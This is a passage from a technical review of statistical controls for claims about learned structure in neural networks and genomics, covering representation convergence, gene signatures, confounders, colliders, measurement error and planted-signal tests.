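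This calibration could properly correct for the extra chances that deep models get at a high score, or it could overcorrect. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in their October preprint *From Plato to Aristotle* that calibrating a maximum over layers can itself remove the CKA trend, so global convergence remains an open question.

An invented example shows one way this could happen. Suppose a language model has two layers. The first has a CKA of 0.50 with a vision model and a chance level of 0.10. The second has a CKA of 0.46, but its chance level is 0.45 because its activations spread over more dimensions. The best real score across the layers is 0.50 and the best shuffled score is about 0.45, so the calibrated score is 0.05/0.55, or 0.09. Calibrated on its own, the first layer would score 0.40/0.90, or 0.44. The test still has the right rate of false positives, but the combined score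 is lower because it subtracts the second layer's chance level from the first layer's score.

This can't affect neighbour overlap much, because its chance level is the same in every layer. The calibration could therefore produce some of the contrast between global and local measures. One solution would be to choose the best pair of layers on half of the images and calibrate only that pair on the other half.

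### Relations and distances at two scales

CKA and neighbour overlap differ in more than scale. CKA uses the sizes of the inner products, while neighbour overlap only uses a list of which items are close. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, a reply from September, point out that the comparison therefore confounds local versus global with relations versus distances. They separate the two with a two-by-two design:

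| | Which items are linked | Which items are linked, and at what distance |
|---|---|---|
| **Local** | Neighbour overlap | Neighbour overlap, weighted by agreement in distance |
| **Global** | Spanning-tree overlap | Spanning-tree overlap, weighted by agreement in distance |

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items. For $n$ items it has $n-1$ links, and the overlap is the share of these links that the two networks' trees have in common. The overlap expected by chance is $2/n$, or about 0.002 for 1,024 items, again regardless of width.

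For the weighted versions, You and colleagues divide each network's distances by its 90th percentile, so that a difference in overall scale doesn't matter. A shared link whose distances are $d_X$ and $d_Y$ then counts as

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_X - \log d_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

instead of 1. Here $\tau$ sets how strict the comparison is, and has nothing to do with the threshold in the calibration. They used the same models, images and layer correction as Gröger and colleagues. The last two columns below give the average rank correlation between a language model's size and its calibrated similarity to a vision model, within families of language models.

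| $\tau$ | Weight of a link that is 10% longer in one network | Score kept, local | Score kept, global | Correlation with size, local | Correlation with size, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distance requirement | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 86% | 83% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39% | 35% | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 0.0001 | practically 0 | 0.08% | 0.23% | 0.29 | 0.13 |

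Without the distance requirement, similarity rose with model size at both scales, and all 204 pairs were significant. With the requirement, the scores fell by about the same amount at both scales and the trend weakened. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on relations locally and globally, but much less on distances. They found the same pattern with cosine similarity, with another definition of distance, and in 143 pairs of video and language models.

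The first half of this conclusion depends on whether the spanning tree is a global measure. The tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and one link can do this for at most two items. At least half of the tree's links therefore join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the rank correlation of 0.968 between the local and global scores across the 204 pairs is unsurprising. You and colleagues acknowledge that the links need not be long. Counting only the tree links between items that aren't among each other's ten nearest neighbours would test global agreement better.

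A moderate, fixed amount of disagreement between the two distances could explain the whole fall in the scores, so the fall doesn't show that they disagree badly. Suppose the logarithms of the distances differ by 0.16 on average (a difference of about 17% in the distances themselves), and these differences follow an exponential distribution. The share of the score that remains would then be $\tau/(\tau + 0.16)$, or 86%, 38% and 5.9% for the first three values of $\tau$. These percentages almost exactly match the local results.

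You and colleagues recognise that a stricter criterion must lower the scores, so they also tested the trend with model size. That trend weakened by a statistically significant amount at both scales, for language models and for vision models. But the strictest settings leave so little to measure that noise alone would flatten a trend. If two networks shared 10% of their neighbours, about 1,000 of the 10,240 neighbour relations would match, and at $\tau = 0.0001$ their weights would add up to less than 1.

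At $\tau = 0.1$, the local correlation with size has already fallen from 0.74 to 0.38 for language models, but only from 0.78 to 0.71 for vision models. So larger vision models still seem to match language models' distances more closely, at least roughly.

The permutation test also doesn't isolate the effect of distances. After a shuffle, the two networks share few links, so the weighted score is low whatever the distances are. A real pair can score above this null just by sharing many links. To test distances separately, a researcher could keep the shared links and shuffle only their lengths.

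Gröger and colleagues had tested local distances in another way, using CKA with a very narrow Gaussian kernel. Raw scores were near 1 and calibrated scores near 0, and they concluded that distances between neighbours don't match across networks. However, this kernel gives two items at a distance of 1 a weight of $e^{-50}$. Raw scores near 1 suggest that it gave nearly every pair of different items a weight close to 0, in which case it could hardly have detected matching distances.

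### Neighbours that share a topic

Agreement about neighbours, the most robust result, may still reflect quite coarse structure. Suppose the 1,024 images fall into 32 topics of 32 images each, and both networks group images by topic but arrange them at random within each topic. Each image's ten neighbours then come from the 31 other images on its topic. The expected overlap is therefore 10/31, or 0.32, compared with a chance level of 0.01, even though the networks have only the topic grouping in common.

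A matched permutation, which shuffles captions only among images on the same topic, would reveal this because the overlap would stay at 0.32. Gröger and colleagues note that grouped items need such restricted shuffles for p-values to be valid. The restriction also affects how to interpret the result. If the agreement disappeared under this control, more capable models might just be better at recognising topics.

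### Agreement between scGPT and Geneformer

Kendiukhov similarly compared scGPT and Geneformer in the screen of 141 hypotheses, using about 320 genes that both models represent. The main method was canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds a weighted sum of each model's dimensions so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further such pairs.

The average canonical correlation between scGPT and Geneformer was 0.80. After alignment, the Geneformer point nearest to a gene's scGPT point belonged to the same gene 72% of the time, compared with 40% for Procrustes alignment, which only allows rotation. Another 19 methods of matching genes between the models averaged less than 1% accuracy, where chance is about 0.3%. One of them, based on how genes respond to perturbations, looked promising in two of three tissues, but the result did not replicate with other random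 seeds.

Kendiukhov reduced each embedding to between 10 and 20 dimensions before applying CCA. With 20 dimensions and 320 genes, unrelated embeddings would typically have canonical correlations of about 0.25, so 0.80 is well above chance. The reported p-value of $3.17 \times 10^{-5}$ is what Fisher's formula gives if the result in each of three tissues exceeded all 160 shuffled results, so it probably reflects the number of shuffles rather than the strength of the agreement.

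The 72% retrieval is hard to reconcile with Kendiukhov's conclusion that the models agree on the shape of gene space but not on where each gene belongs, and that translating between them gene by gene is impossible. A likelier explanation for the methods' different results is that they had different information. CCA and Procrustes fit the alignment using a list of which points represent the same gene. Several of the other methods had to work out the matches mostly from the shapes of the two clouds of points, and many wrong matches may fit two imperfectly similar shapes about equally well. The description of the CCA test also mentions no held-out genes. If the same genes were used for fitting and testing, 72% is too optimistic.

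In one comparison between an image model and a text model, matching accuracy depended heavily on the number of known pairs. Sarkar (2026), in *On the Spectral Geometry of Cross-Modal Representations*, tried to match 1,000 photographs with their captions. Procrustes alignment found the right caption for 12.1% of photographs with 100 known pairs and 55.5% with 500, though the test seems to include the pairs used for fitting. A method that used only the shapes of the two neighbour graphs, without known pairs, found 0.7%.

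Sarkar also reports that the two graphs have similar spectra (lists of eigenvalues) and takes this as a sign that the models are equally complex. A permutation test can't show whether this similarity is more than chance, because shuffling the pairs leaves both spectra unchanged. Comparing the graphs with ones from random networks could test this.

### Shared biology or shared data

Kendiukhov argues that the agreement between scGPT and Geneformer almost certainly reflects real biology, because the models have different architectures, training goals and training data. The paper compares the models to two independent maps of a city that put the landmarks in the same places.

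However, both embeddings came from the same kinds of tissue, and co-expression in those cells could make them similar even without training. Gröger and colleagues found that two unrelated random networks with the same inputs had a calibrated CKA of zero, but those inputs were Gaussian noise, which has no co-expression for a random network to preserve. Running untrained copies of scGPT and Geneformer on the same cells would show how much of the agreement comes from the input.

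Simple properties of individual genes could also explain the similarity. If both models put very active genes at one end of the space and rarely detected ones at the other, their distances between genes would agree even if neither model had learned how genes interact. Shuffling gene identities only among genes with similar activity and variance would control for this.

Agreement that survives both controls must come from something the two models learned, but it could still be a regularity of the data. Suppose separating tissue into single cells switches on the same stress genes in every laboratory. Both models would learn to place those genes together, as would any other model with similar training data. The pattern would be real and repeatable, but it would come from the experiment rather than the living tissue.

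*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, also argues that the evidence for the Platonic hypothesis supports a more modest claim, that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produced their observations. It warns that without an independent way to decide what a representation is about, researchers risk mistaking spurious correlations for genuine representation.

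Shared statistics can also reflect facts about the world, such as the co-expression of genes or the order of the months, which language models can pick up from word counts. The agreement between scGPT and Geneformer is good evidence that the structure isn't a quirk of one model, but it is not evidence for regulation in particular, because two models that had learned only co-expression would also agree. To distinguish regulation from co-expression, a researcher could take pairs of genes that both models place unusually close together for their level of co-expression, and check whether suppressing one gene changes the other more often than in matched pairs that the models place far apart.

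## Audits of many published claims at once

Most of the re-tests so far examined one claim or one family of models. A few studies have applied the same control to dozens of published claims, which gives a first idea of how often such claims fail.

### Random gene signatures in breast cancer

A gene signature is a set of genes whose combined activity marks some biological state, such as wound healing or a lack of oxygen. Hundreds of cancer studies have used signatures to argue that a mechanism matters in human cancer. The researchers study the mechanism in animals or cultured cells, derive a signature of it, and show that the signature predicts how long patients survive.

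Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, tested whether gene signatures predicted survival in 295 patients. For each signature, they used PCA to combine its genes into one score, split the patients at the median score and compared survival in the two halves. They began with three signatures that should have nothing to do with cancer, including one for the effect of laughing after a meal and one for social defeat in mice. All three predicted survival, and 77% of randomly drawn gene sets also did at p < 0.05.

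They then compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random sets of the same size. Of the 47, 42 predicted survival, but 28 did not do significantly better than random genes, and 11 of those did worse than the median random set. (The paper also says that 18 signatures passed, which leaves one unaccounted for.)

The main reason is proliferation, the rate at which cells divide, which doctors have long used to predict the course of breast cancer. In these patients, 58% of all measured genes correlated with it. Suppose that each gene has a correlation of $r$ with proliferation and otherwise varies independently. The average of $m$ genes then has a correlation of

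$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + (1-r^2)/m}}.$$

For $r = 0.3$, this is 0.71 with 10 genes and 0.95 with 100. A large random set therefore measures proliferation well even if each gene in it does so poorly. This fits the data, in which 26% of single genes and more than 90% of random sets of over 100 genes predicted survival.

To remove the effect, Venet and colleagues built a proliferation index from 131 genes whose activity rises and falls with that of PCNA, a gene involved in copying DNA, in healthy tissues. They then subtracted from each gene's activity whatever the index predicted. Most of the association with survival disappeared, for both published and random signatures. Since any damage to the data could weaken an association, they also repeated the adjustment with the index values shuffled among patients, and the associations remained. Deleting known cell-division genes from a signature did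 not remove the effect, because many other genes carry the same signal. Similarly, the calendar circle remained when Karkada and colleagues deleted the co-occurrences between months.

About 18 signatures passed the comparison with random genes, when two or three would have passed by chance. But a signature can pass just by tracking proliferation more closely than random genes do. The few signatures that still predicted survival strongly after adjustment for proliferation are better evidence of a separate mechanism. These results don't affect the signatures' use in the clinic, since a marker can predict survival accurately even if the reason is unknown.

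### Objections and a test in another cancer

*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, which defends its own signature, objects that the three unrelated signatures had fairly weak effects and came from one group of patients. It also points out that a real signature predicts a direction, such as worse survival, which a random set would get right only half the time. It would therefore halve the number of random successes, and halve it again for signatures that combine genes with raised and lowered activity.

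Two halvings would still leave about 19% of random sets, compared with 1.25% if random genes had no link to survival. The comparison with 1,000 random sets also answers the objection about weak effects, because a published signature had to be more strongly associated with survival than the random sets were. Testing on new patients doesn't rule out proliferation as the explanation, because it predicts survival in them too. In a second group of patients, Venet and colleagues found that about 30% of published signatures beat random sets, an even lower share than in the first group.

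The problem may be smaller in other cancers. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* put more than five million random gene sets through the same selection procedure used to produce its own 36-gene signature. Only 1,138 of the results predicted outcome in all three of the first patient groups, and none did in a fourth. The 36-gene signature did better than most of them. This null is stricter than drawing 36 random genes because the random sets can also benefit from the selection. However, the breast cancer figures each come from a single patient group, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

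### Disease modules on rewired networks

Active module identification methods search a network of protein interactions for disease mechanisms. Given data on gene activity in patients, they return a module, a group of linked proteins whose genes behave unusually. *On the limits of active module identification* (Lazareva, Baumbach and colleagues, 2021) compared the modules that eight algorithms found in real networks with those they found in random networks with the same node degrees. Only DOMINO found more meaningful modules in the real networks, according to *DOMINO stars in an active module discovery benchmark* (2021) from Tel Aviv University, which developed DOMINO.

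Node degree alone can produce a module that looks meaningful, as an invented example shows. If 5% of genes behave unusually in some disease, a protein with 200 links will have about ten of them among its partners, while a protein with four links will usually have none. An algorithm that tries to connect the unusual genes will therefore go through the proteins with the most links, in both the real network and a rewired one. Biologists have often studied these proteins more than others, so databases link them to many diseases and the module looks meaningful.

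DOMINO's survival shows that it uses information in the links. A later study, *Inferring and evaluating network medicine-based disease modules with nextflow*, found that DOMINO's modules for the same disease resembled each other even when they came from different networks. But these algorithms start from a list of known disease genes, which the modules usually keep. The study concludes that these genes are the main reason modules look specific to a disease.

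### Gene categories in brain atlases

Brain atlases record the activity of thousands of genes in each region. Researchers correlate each gene's activity across regions with another map of the brain, such as the density of a cell type, and look for categories of genes with unusually high average correlations. The usual null assigns genes to categories at random.

Fulcher, Arnatkeviciute and Fornito (2021), in *Overcoming false-positive gene-category enrichment*, became suspicious because studies of very different brain maps kept reporting the same gene categories. They ran the standard analysis on 10,000 maps of random numbers, where every significant category is a false positive. The table gives the false-positive rates after correction for multiple testing.

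| Brain maps | Gene activity | Mouse, average category | Mouse, worst category | Human, average category | Human, worst category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Randomised | 0.002% | 0.03% | 0.002% | 0.03% |
| Random | Real | 1.5% | 23% | 1.0% | 25% |
| Random but smooth | Real | 2.8% | 37% | 2.2% | 36% |

Fulcher and colleagues report that the rate increases 875-fold in mice and 582-fold in humans from the first row to the second. The increases are this large partly because the starting rate is almost zero. Even so, an average rate of 1.5% means about 15 false categories per map for every 1,000 tested, which is enough to make up the main results of a paper.

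Co-expression within categories is the main cause. If a category has $m$ genes whose activity patterns have an average correlation of $\bar r$, its average score varies more across random maps than the score of $m$ uncorrelated genes, by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\,\bar r}.$$

With 40 genes and $\bar r = 0.3$, the factor is about 3.6. A score three standard deviations above the null should occur about once in 740 tests but would occur for one random map in five. Genes for brain functions are especially co-expressed, so the false positives look plausible. For example, the gene category "learning" was significant for 20% of random maps in mice.

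In 76 published analyses, researchers reported categories with high false-positive rates more often than other categories. This suggests that some of those results are false but doesn't prove it, because brain-related categories would also appear often if the associations were real.

Fulcher and colleagues proposed randomising the brain map instead of the gene data, with or without preserving the map's smoothness. They tested this on 14 maps they chose, which showed cell densities and the connections between regions. Nine maps had significant gene categories under the usual null, one did under random maps, and none did under smooth random maps, the strictest null. But most of these tests used only 38 regions of mouse cortex, so they may have lacked the power to detect real associations.

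Randomising the map instead of the genes doesn't always make the test stricter. For the density of inhibitory neurons, it raised the number of significant gene categories from 8 to 149. This map follows the main gradient of gene activity across the cortex, so many genes correlate with it and few categories stand out from random genes. The usual null compares how well a category and other genes match the same map, while the new one compares how well the same category matches this map and random maps.

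### Data leakage across fields

Data leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches a model during training, for example when similar proteins appear in both the training and test sets. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews that had found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. Princeton University's online continuation of the list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. These totals grow as more people look for errors, so they don't measure how common leakage is.

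Kapoor and Narayanan's 2022 preprint *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* lists 20 reviews but gives the number of papers examined for only 11. Those 11 reviews found problems in 297 of 487 papers, or 61%. The share ranged from 19% in software engineering to 100% in radiology, satellite imaging and computer security. The average is hard to interpret because the range is so wide and the reviews looked for different errors.

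Kapoor and Narayanan also re-analysed studies that predict civil wars. Every paper that claimed complex models outperform logistic regression, a much older method, failed to reproduce because of leakage. Once the errors were corrected, the complex models were not substantially better.

### No comparable count for interpretability

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how often interpretability papers report random or matched controls. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) comes closest, with an audit of ten well-known and recent papers. Lin and Liu judged that none of the ten included a test that could falsify its causal claim, though three had a partial one. They chose the papers deliberately and say the sample can't show how common the problem is.

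Their categories also don't match a count of controls. They list seven papers as having no such test, but one of these, the 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues, did compare SAEs on trained and random transformers. A second audit covered 30 papers but used only titles, abstracts and publication details, which could easily omit a control.

Other surveys measure something broader than the use of null controls. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) used a language model to classify papers from six machine learning conferences. About 56% claimed to test whether their explanations were faithful to the model, but such a test need not include a random control. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examined the code and data of 30 interpretability projects, ten by people and 20 by AI agents. About 80% failed at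 least one of the checks on consistency, effect size and statistical significance, but a project could pass the significance check using a weak null.

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, covers one relevant control, the shuffled-label test that Adebayo and colleagues applied to saliency maps. It found this test reported only for methods that score the importance of input features, although the test would also work for other kinds of explanation.

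Researchers don't always use the controls they recommend. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) re-analysed an audit of interpretability in genomics. The audit's guidelines require a comparison with a random baseline, but its own scores for how well explanations matched known DNA patterns had none.

### Why these failure rates are not base rates

Auditors choose claims they already suspect, as Fulcher and colleagues did, so these audits don't show that about 60% of claims about learned structure are false. Suppose 200 of 1,000 published claims would fail a stronger control, and auditors test 10% of those but only 2% of the rest. They would test 20 claims that fail and 16 that pass, a failure rate of 56%, although the rate among all 1,000 is 20%. If readers then heard about every failure but only half of the passes, the apparent rate would rise to 71%.

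Successful replications get less attention because they seem to add little. Kapoor and Narayanan cite evidence that papers that fail to replicate receive more citations than those that replicate, so an auditor who starts with the most cited work may also find more failures than a random sample would contain.

Unpublished controls can bias the figures in the other direction. A researcher whose result disappears under a stronger null may abandon the project or publish only the weaker comparison. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a public platform for negative results and reproductions that don't fit into papers. Without such records, results will tend to look as if they survived the original researchers' controls more often than they did. Kendiukhov's screen of 141 hypotheses is unusual in reporting its failures, but an AI agent generated the hypotheses, so they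 aren't a sample of published claims.

The audited claims also tend to fail together. The module-finding algorithms relied on similar networks. Proliferation affected nearly all the breast cancer signatures, so 28 failed signatures are closer to one discovery about breast cancer data than to 28 separate ones. The audits aren't fully independent either, since List and Blumenthal were on the team that tested the module-finding algorithms and also co-wrote the benchmark of protein-interaction models.

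Researchers could estimate how often interpretability claims fail under stronger controls by drawing papers at random, choosing the control for each type of claim before seeing any results, and publishing every outcome. With 100 papers, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points. The researchers would also need to report how much of each effect remained, since a claim can lose half its effect and still pass.

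## When a stronger control removes a real effect or misses a false one

Counting the claims that fail a stronger control makes sense only if each control suits its claim. Some controls remove a real effect because they hold constant what the effect works through, and others miss a false effect because they measure the simpler explanation badly.

### Two causal diagrams for the same counts

In the example of 1,000 gene pairs, regulatory pairs lay unusually close together, but matching on co-expression removed the whole effect. The example treated co-expression as a confounder:

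$$\text{regulatory label} \leftarrow \text{co-expression} \rightarrow \text{closeness}$$

This could happen if biologists mostly look for regulation among genes that are active together, so that co-expressed pairs are more likely to get the label.

But regulation also causes co-expression, since a target's activity follows its regulator's. That would make co-expression a mediator, a variable through which the effect passes:

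$$\text{regulation} \rightarrow \text{co-expression} \rightarrow \text{closeness}$$

Both diagrams fit the counts exactly. In the confounder version, half the pairs are strongly co-expressed, and the chance of a regulatory label is 16% for those pairs and 4% for the rest. In the mediator version, 10% of pairs are regulatory, and the chance of strong co-expression is 80% for those pairs and 46.7% for the rest. Either way, 80 regulatory pairs are strongly co-expressed and 20 are not, and closeness depends only on co-expression, so no shuffle of these data can be used to determine which diagram is correct.

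The diagrams do differ on the effect of creating a new regulatory link. A new link would raise the pair's chance of lying close from 38.7% to 52% in the mediator version, but wouldn't change it in the confounder version. Matched permutation finds no effect in either case, which is correct if the question is whether regulation affects closeness other than through co-expression. But this doesn't show that regulation has no effect on the embedding.

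*Confounding and collinearity in regression analysis* describes the difference between confounders and mediators as conceptual. Both are associated with the cause and the outcome, but only a mediator lies on the path between them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about neural networks in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. A correlation could come from a direct cause or a confounder, and researchers have to intervene to tell which.

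For genes, a researcher could mutate a regulator's binding site near its target gene and check whether co-expression falls. If it does, co-expression is at least partly a mediator for that pair. Running the edited cells through the model would then show whether the two genes move apart in the embedding. Measurements over time also help, because a target should respond after its regulator does, but they are weaker evidence. Two genes with a shared regulator can respond at different speeds and look as if one controls the other.

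In real cells, co-expression is probably both a confounder and a mediator, so it may be better to match on a source of the confounding, such as whether two genes are active in the same cell types, and let co-expression within each cell type vary.

### Controls that create or enlarge a bias

A collider is a variable that two others both influence. Matching on a collider makes its causes correlate, even if they are unrelated.

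Co-expression can be a collider too. Suppose that, of another 1,000 gene pairs, 100 are regulatory and 200 share a pathway, with 20 in both groups. A pair is co-expressed if it is regulatory or shares a pathway, which gives 280 co-expressed pairs. The model places two genes close together only if they share a pathway, so regulation has no effect on distance. Among the co-expressed pairs, only 20 of the 100 regulatory ones share a pathway, but all 180 of the others do, because they have no other reason to be co-expressed. After matching on co-expression, the genes in regulatory pairs therefore seem unusually far apart (20% of these pairs are close, compared with 100% of the others). Real pairs have many reasons to be co-expressed, so the bias would be smaller, but it could still cancel a real tendency for genes in regulatory pairs to lie close together.

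Geneticists looking for variants that influence a trait usually adjust for principal components to remove the effects of ancestry. Grinde, Browning and colleagues (2024), in *Adjusting for principal components can induce collider bias in genome-wide association studies*, showed that this adjustment can itself bias the results. Some components reflect variants in a few places in the genome instead of ancestry. If a component depends on variants on two chromosomes, adjusting for it makes them correlate, and a variant with no effect on the trait can seem to influence it because the other one does. According to the preprint, *Adjusting for principal components can induce spurious associations in genome-wide association studies*, the usual check for excess false positives is not sensitive to this error, which may be why earlier studies missed it.

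*A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) gives the general rule from causal theory that a valid set of controls blocks every non-causal path between the cause and the outcome. The set also leaves out every variable on the causal path and everything those variables influence. The right controls therefore depend on the causal diagram and on which effect the researcher wants to measure.

A control can also make an existing bias worse. Pearl (2012), in *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates*, analysed variables that influence the supposed cause much more than the outcome. Let $X$ be the supposed cause, with variance 1, and let a hidden confounder give it a false slope of 0.16 on the outcome. Another variable $Z$ explains 64% of the variance in $X$ and has no other connection to the outcome. Controlling for $Z$ removes that harmless variation and leaves the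 confounding in place, so the false slope becomes

$$\frac{0.16}{1 - 0.64} \approx 0.44.$$

In gene data, $Z$ might be how thoroughly biologists have studied a gene, if that strongly affects its labels but not its embedding. Also matching on $Z$ as a precaution could nearly triple the error.

### Confounders measured with error

Even a correct causal diagram doesn't help much if the researcher measures the confounder badly. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ each have a correlation of 0.6 with a hidden cause and are otherwise independent. Their correlation with each other is $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, and controlling for the hidden cause itself would reduce it to zero.

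Now suppose that the researcher has only a measurement $M$ with a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of its variance comes from the true quantity and the rest is noise. The correlation of $M$ with both $X$ and $Y$ is $0.6 \times \sqrt{0.7} \approx 0.50$. After controlling for $M$, the correlation between $X$ and $Y$ is

$$\frac{r_{XY} - r_{XM}\,r_{YM}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{XM}^2)(1-r_{YM}^2)}} = \frac{0.36 - 0.252}{1 - 0.252} \approx 0.14.$$

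With 1,000 cases, the estimated direct link is about 4.6 standard errors from zero, with a p-value below 0.00001, even though the true direct link is zero. With 100 cases, the estimate would usually not be significant, so collecting more data makes the false finding more likely.

Controlling for a noisy measure of a confounder can leave a false link in place. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, both of which rise in hot weather. Over 120 days, the two had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, reduced it only to 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions, the correlation that remained after controlling for the ratings was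 significant 92% of the time.

A reliability of 0.8, which psychologists usually consider acceptable, can be too low. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated that, with 30,000 cases and correlations of only 0.2 with the confounder, it gives a false-positive rate of 25% instead of 5%. The rate is often highest at reliabilities between about 0.3 and 0.7. Very noisy measurements can hide the false link as well as real ones.

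They recommend structural equation models, which estimate the link between the underlying quantities and allow for measurement error. If the reliability is unknown, they suggest repeating the analysis with a range of plausible values. The conclusion can depend on the value assumed. In the calculation above, the correct reliability of 0.7 brings the remaining correlation to zero, while 0.8 leaves 0.07 and 0.6 gives −0.10.

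A researcher could estimate the reliability of a co-expression measurement by splitting the cells at random into two halves and correlating the values from each half. This correlation reflects noise from having few cells, but not the difference between the tissue under test and the many tissues in scGPT's training data.

### How wide the bins can be

Sorting items into bins also measures the confounder imprecisely. Suppose the hidden cause in the same example follows a normal distribution and the researcher knows its exact values. Matching items only within equal-sized bins would still leave some of the false correlation.

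| Number of bins | Correlation left between $X$ and $Y$ |
|---|---|
| 1 (no matching) | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.055 |
| 10 | 0.023 |

Kendiukhov used five bins for co-expression. With five bins, the leftover correlation in this example would be significant about half the time with 1,300 cases and nearly always with 5,000.

Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, calculated how much this can matter in general. The false-positive rate of a matched permutation test exceeds the intended level by at most

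$$4 \sum_k (m_k - 1)\, d_X^{(k)}\, d_Y^{(k)},$$

where $m_k$ is the number of items in bin $k$. The terms $d_X^{(k)}$ and $d_Y^{(k)}$ measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the distributions of $X$ and $Y$ change with the confounder inside that bin. Because the two are multiplied, the test stays valid if either one is nearly constant within bins. A researcher who matches gene pairs on co-expression therefore needs bins in which either the chance of a regulatory label or the distribution of distances hardly changes.

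Narrow bins are the obvious solution, but they reduce power. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021), which proposed the test in this form, warned that bins narrow enough to prevent false positives can be too narrow to detect real effects. Chen and colleagues found a smaller cost in a simple linear model. For weak effects, bins of $m$ items keep a fraction

$$\sqrt{\frac{m-1}{m}}$$

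of the best possible signal-to-noise ratio. That is 0.71 for pairs and 0.89 for groups of five, so a test on pairs needs about twice as much data as the best possible test, and a test on groups of five about a quarter more. Given enough data, very fine matching is affordable.

With few positives, however, fine matching leaves too few permutations. If a database lists only five regulatory pairs and the researcher matches each with one other pair, there are $2^5 = 32$ ways to assign the labels. The p-value can't fall below 1/32, or 0.031, so the result can't pass a correction for testing 12 layers. Three matches for each regulatory pair would give $4^5 = 1{,}024$ arrangements and a minimum p-value below 0.001.

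However its bins are chosen, a matched test needs some assumption to be useful, such as that items with similar co-expression are otherwise comparable. Chen and colleagues cite a theorem by Shah and Peters that explains why. When the confounder is continuous, a test that keeps its false-positive rate at 5% for every possible continuous distribution can't detect any real effect that the confounder doesn't explain more than 5% of the time.

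### Other reasons a test can miss a real effect

Kendiukhov's strict audit required a result to beat every null. This is reasonable if the claim is that none of the nulls explains the result, and it needs no correction for the number of nulls. But it is conservative, and one unsuitable null, such as one that matches on a mediator or creates loops by rewiring, can make a real effect fail the audit even though it beats every suitable null. A report of such an audit should therefore name the null that set the threshold.

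Errors in the labels also weaken real signals. Let $a$ be the share of labelled regulatory pairs that are not really regulatory in the tissue under test, and $b$ the share of supposedly non-regulatory pairs that are. If these errors are unrelated to the network's score, then

$$\text{measured AUROC} - 0.5 = (1 - a - b)\,(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5).$$

With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, a true AUROC of 0.60 becomes 0.56, and detecting the effect takes nearly three times as many pairs. Missing entries alone have little effect on the AUROC when real links are rare, because $b$ is then small. Links that exist only in other tissues can lower it much more, because they raise $a$.

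### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test can provide evidence that an effect is absent, or at least too small to matter. The researcher first chooses the smallest effect that would matter, then checks whether the data rule out effects that large or larger in either direction. They do if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between minus and plus that value, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level.

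If 0.01 is the smallest gain in AUROC that matters, the gain from adding Geneformer's attention scores to gene-level features counts as equivalent to zero, because its whole confidence interval was well within 0.01 of zero. The gain of 0.008 from diffusion distance is less clear. If its standard error were 0.006, its 90% interval would run from −0.002 to 0.018, which is compatible with both no effect and one that matters.

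In the original example of 1,000 gene pairs, the matched difference was zero. Its standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the 90% interval runs from about −8 to 8 points. A researcher who cares about a difference of 5 points can't claim that the effect is absent. Supporting that claim would take nearly three times as many pairs, even if the observed difference were zero again.

### Planted signals

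Researchers can also find out what a test can detect by inserting an effect of known size and checking whether the test finds it. Geneticists do this with simulated traits, where they know which genes affect the trait. *Interrogating population structure and its impact on association tests* used a simulated trait with nine causal genes and varied the number of principal components in the adjustment. The table shows the results for one simulated dataset.

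| Adjustment | False findings | Found the two genes with the largest effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental factors only | 65 | yes |
| Environmental factors and ethnicity | 57 | yes |
| 10 principal components | 6 | yes |
| 15 principal components | 5 | yes |
| 100 principal components | 1 | yes |
| 200 principal components | 0 | no |

The strictest adjustment eliminated every finding, true or false. Without the planted genes, a researcher could easily have taken that result as proof that all the earlier findings were false.

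The same check works for embeddings. In the gene-pair example, a researcher could make regulatory pairs more likely to lie close together than other pairs with the same level of co-expression, then run the matched test many times. A one-sided test at the 5% level would detect a difference of 5 percentage points about a quarter of the time and a difference of 15 points about 90% of the time. The perfect ring of genes was also a planted signal, so the rewiring test's failure to detect it shows a fault in the test.

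Where the researcher plants the signal also determines how much of the analysis is tested. Moving points in the embedding tests only the statistics. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues added regulation to simulated cells and trained the model on them, which tests every step from the cells to the conclusion.

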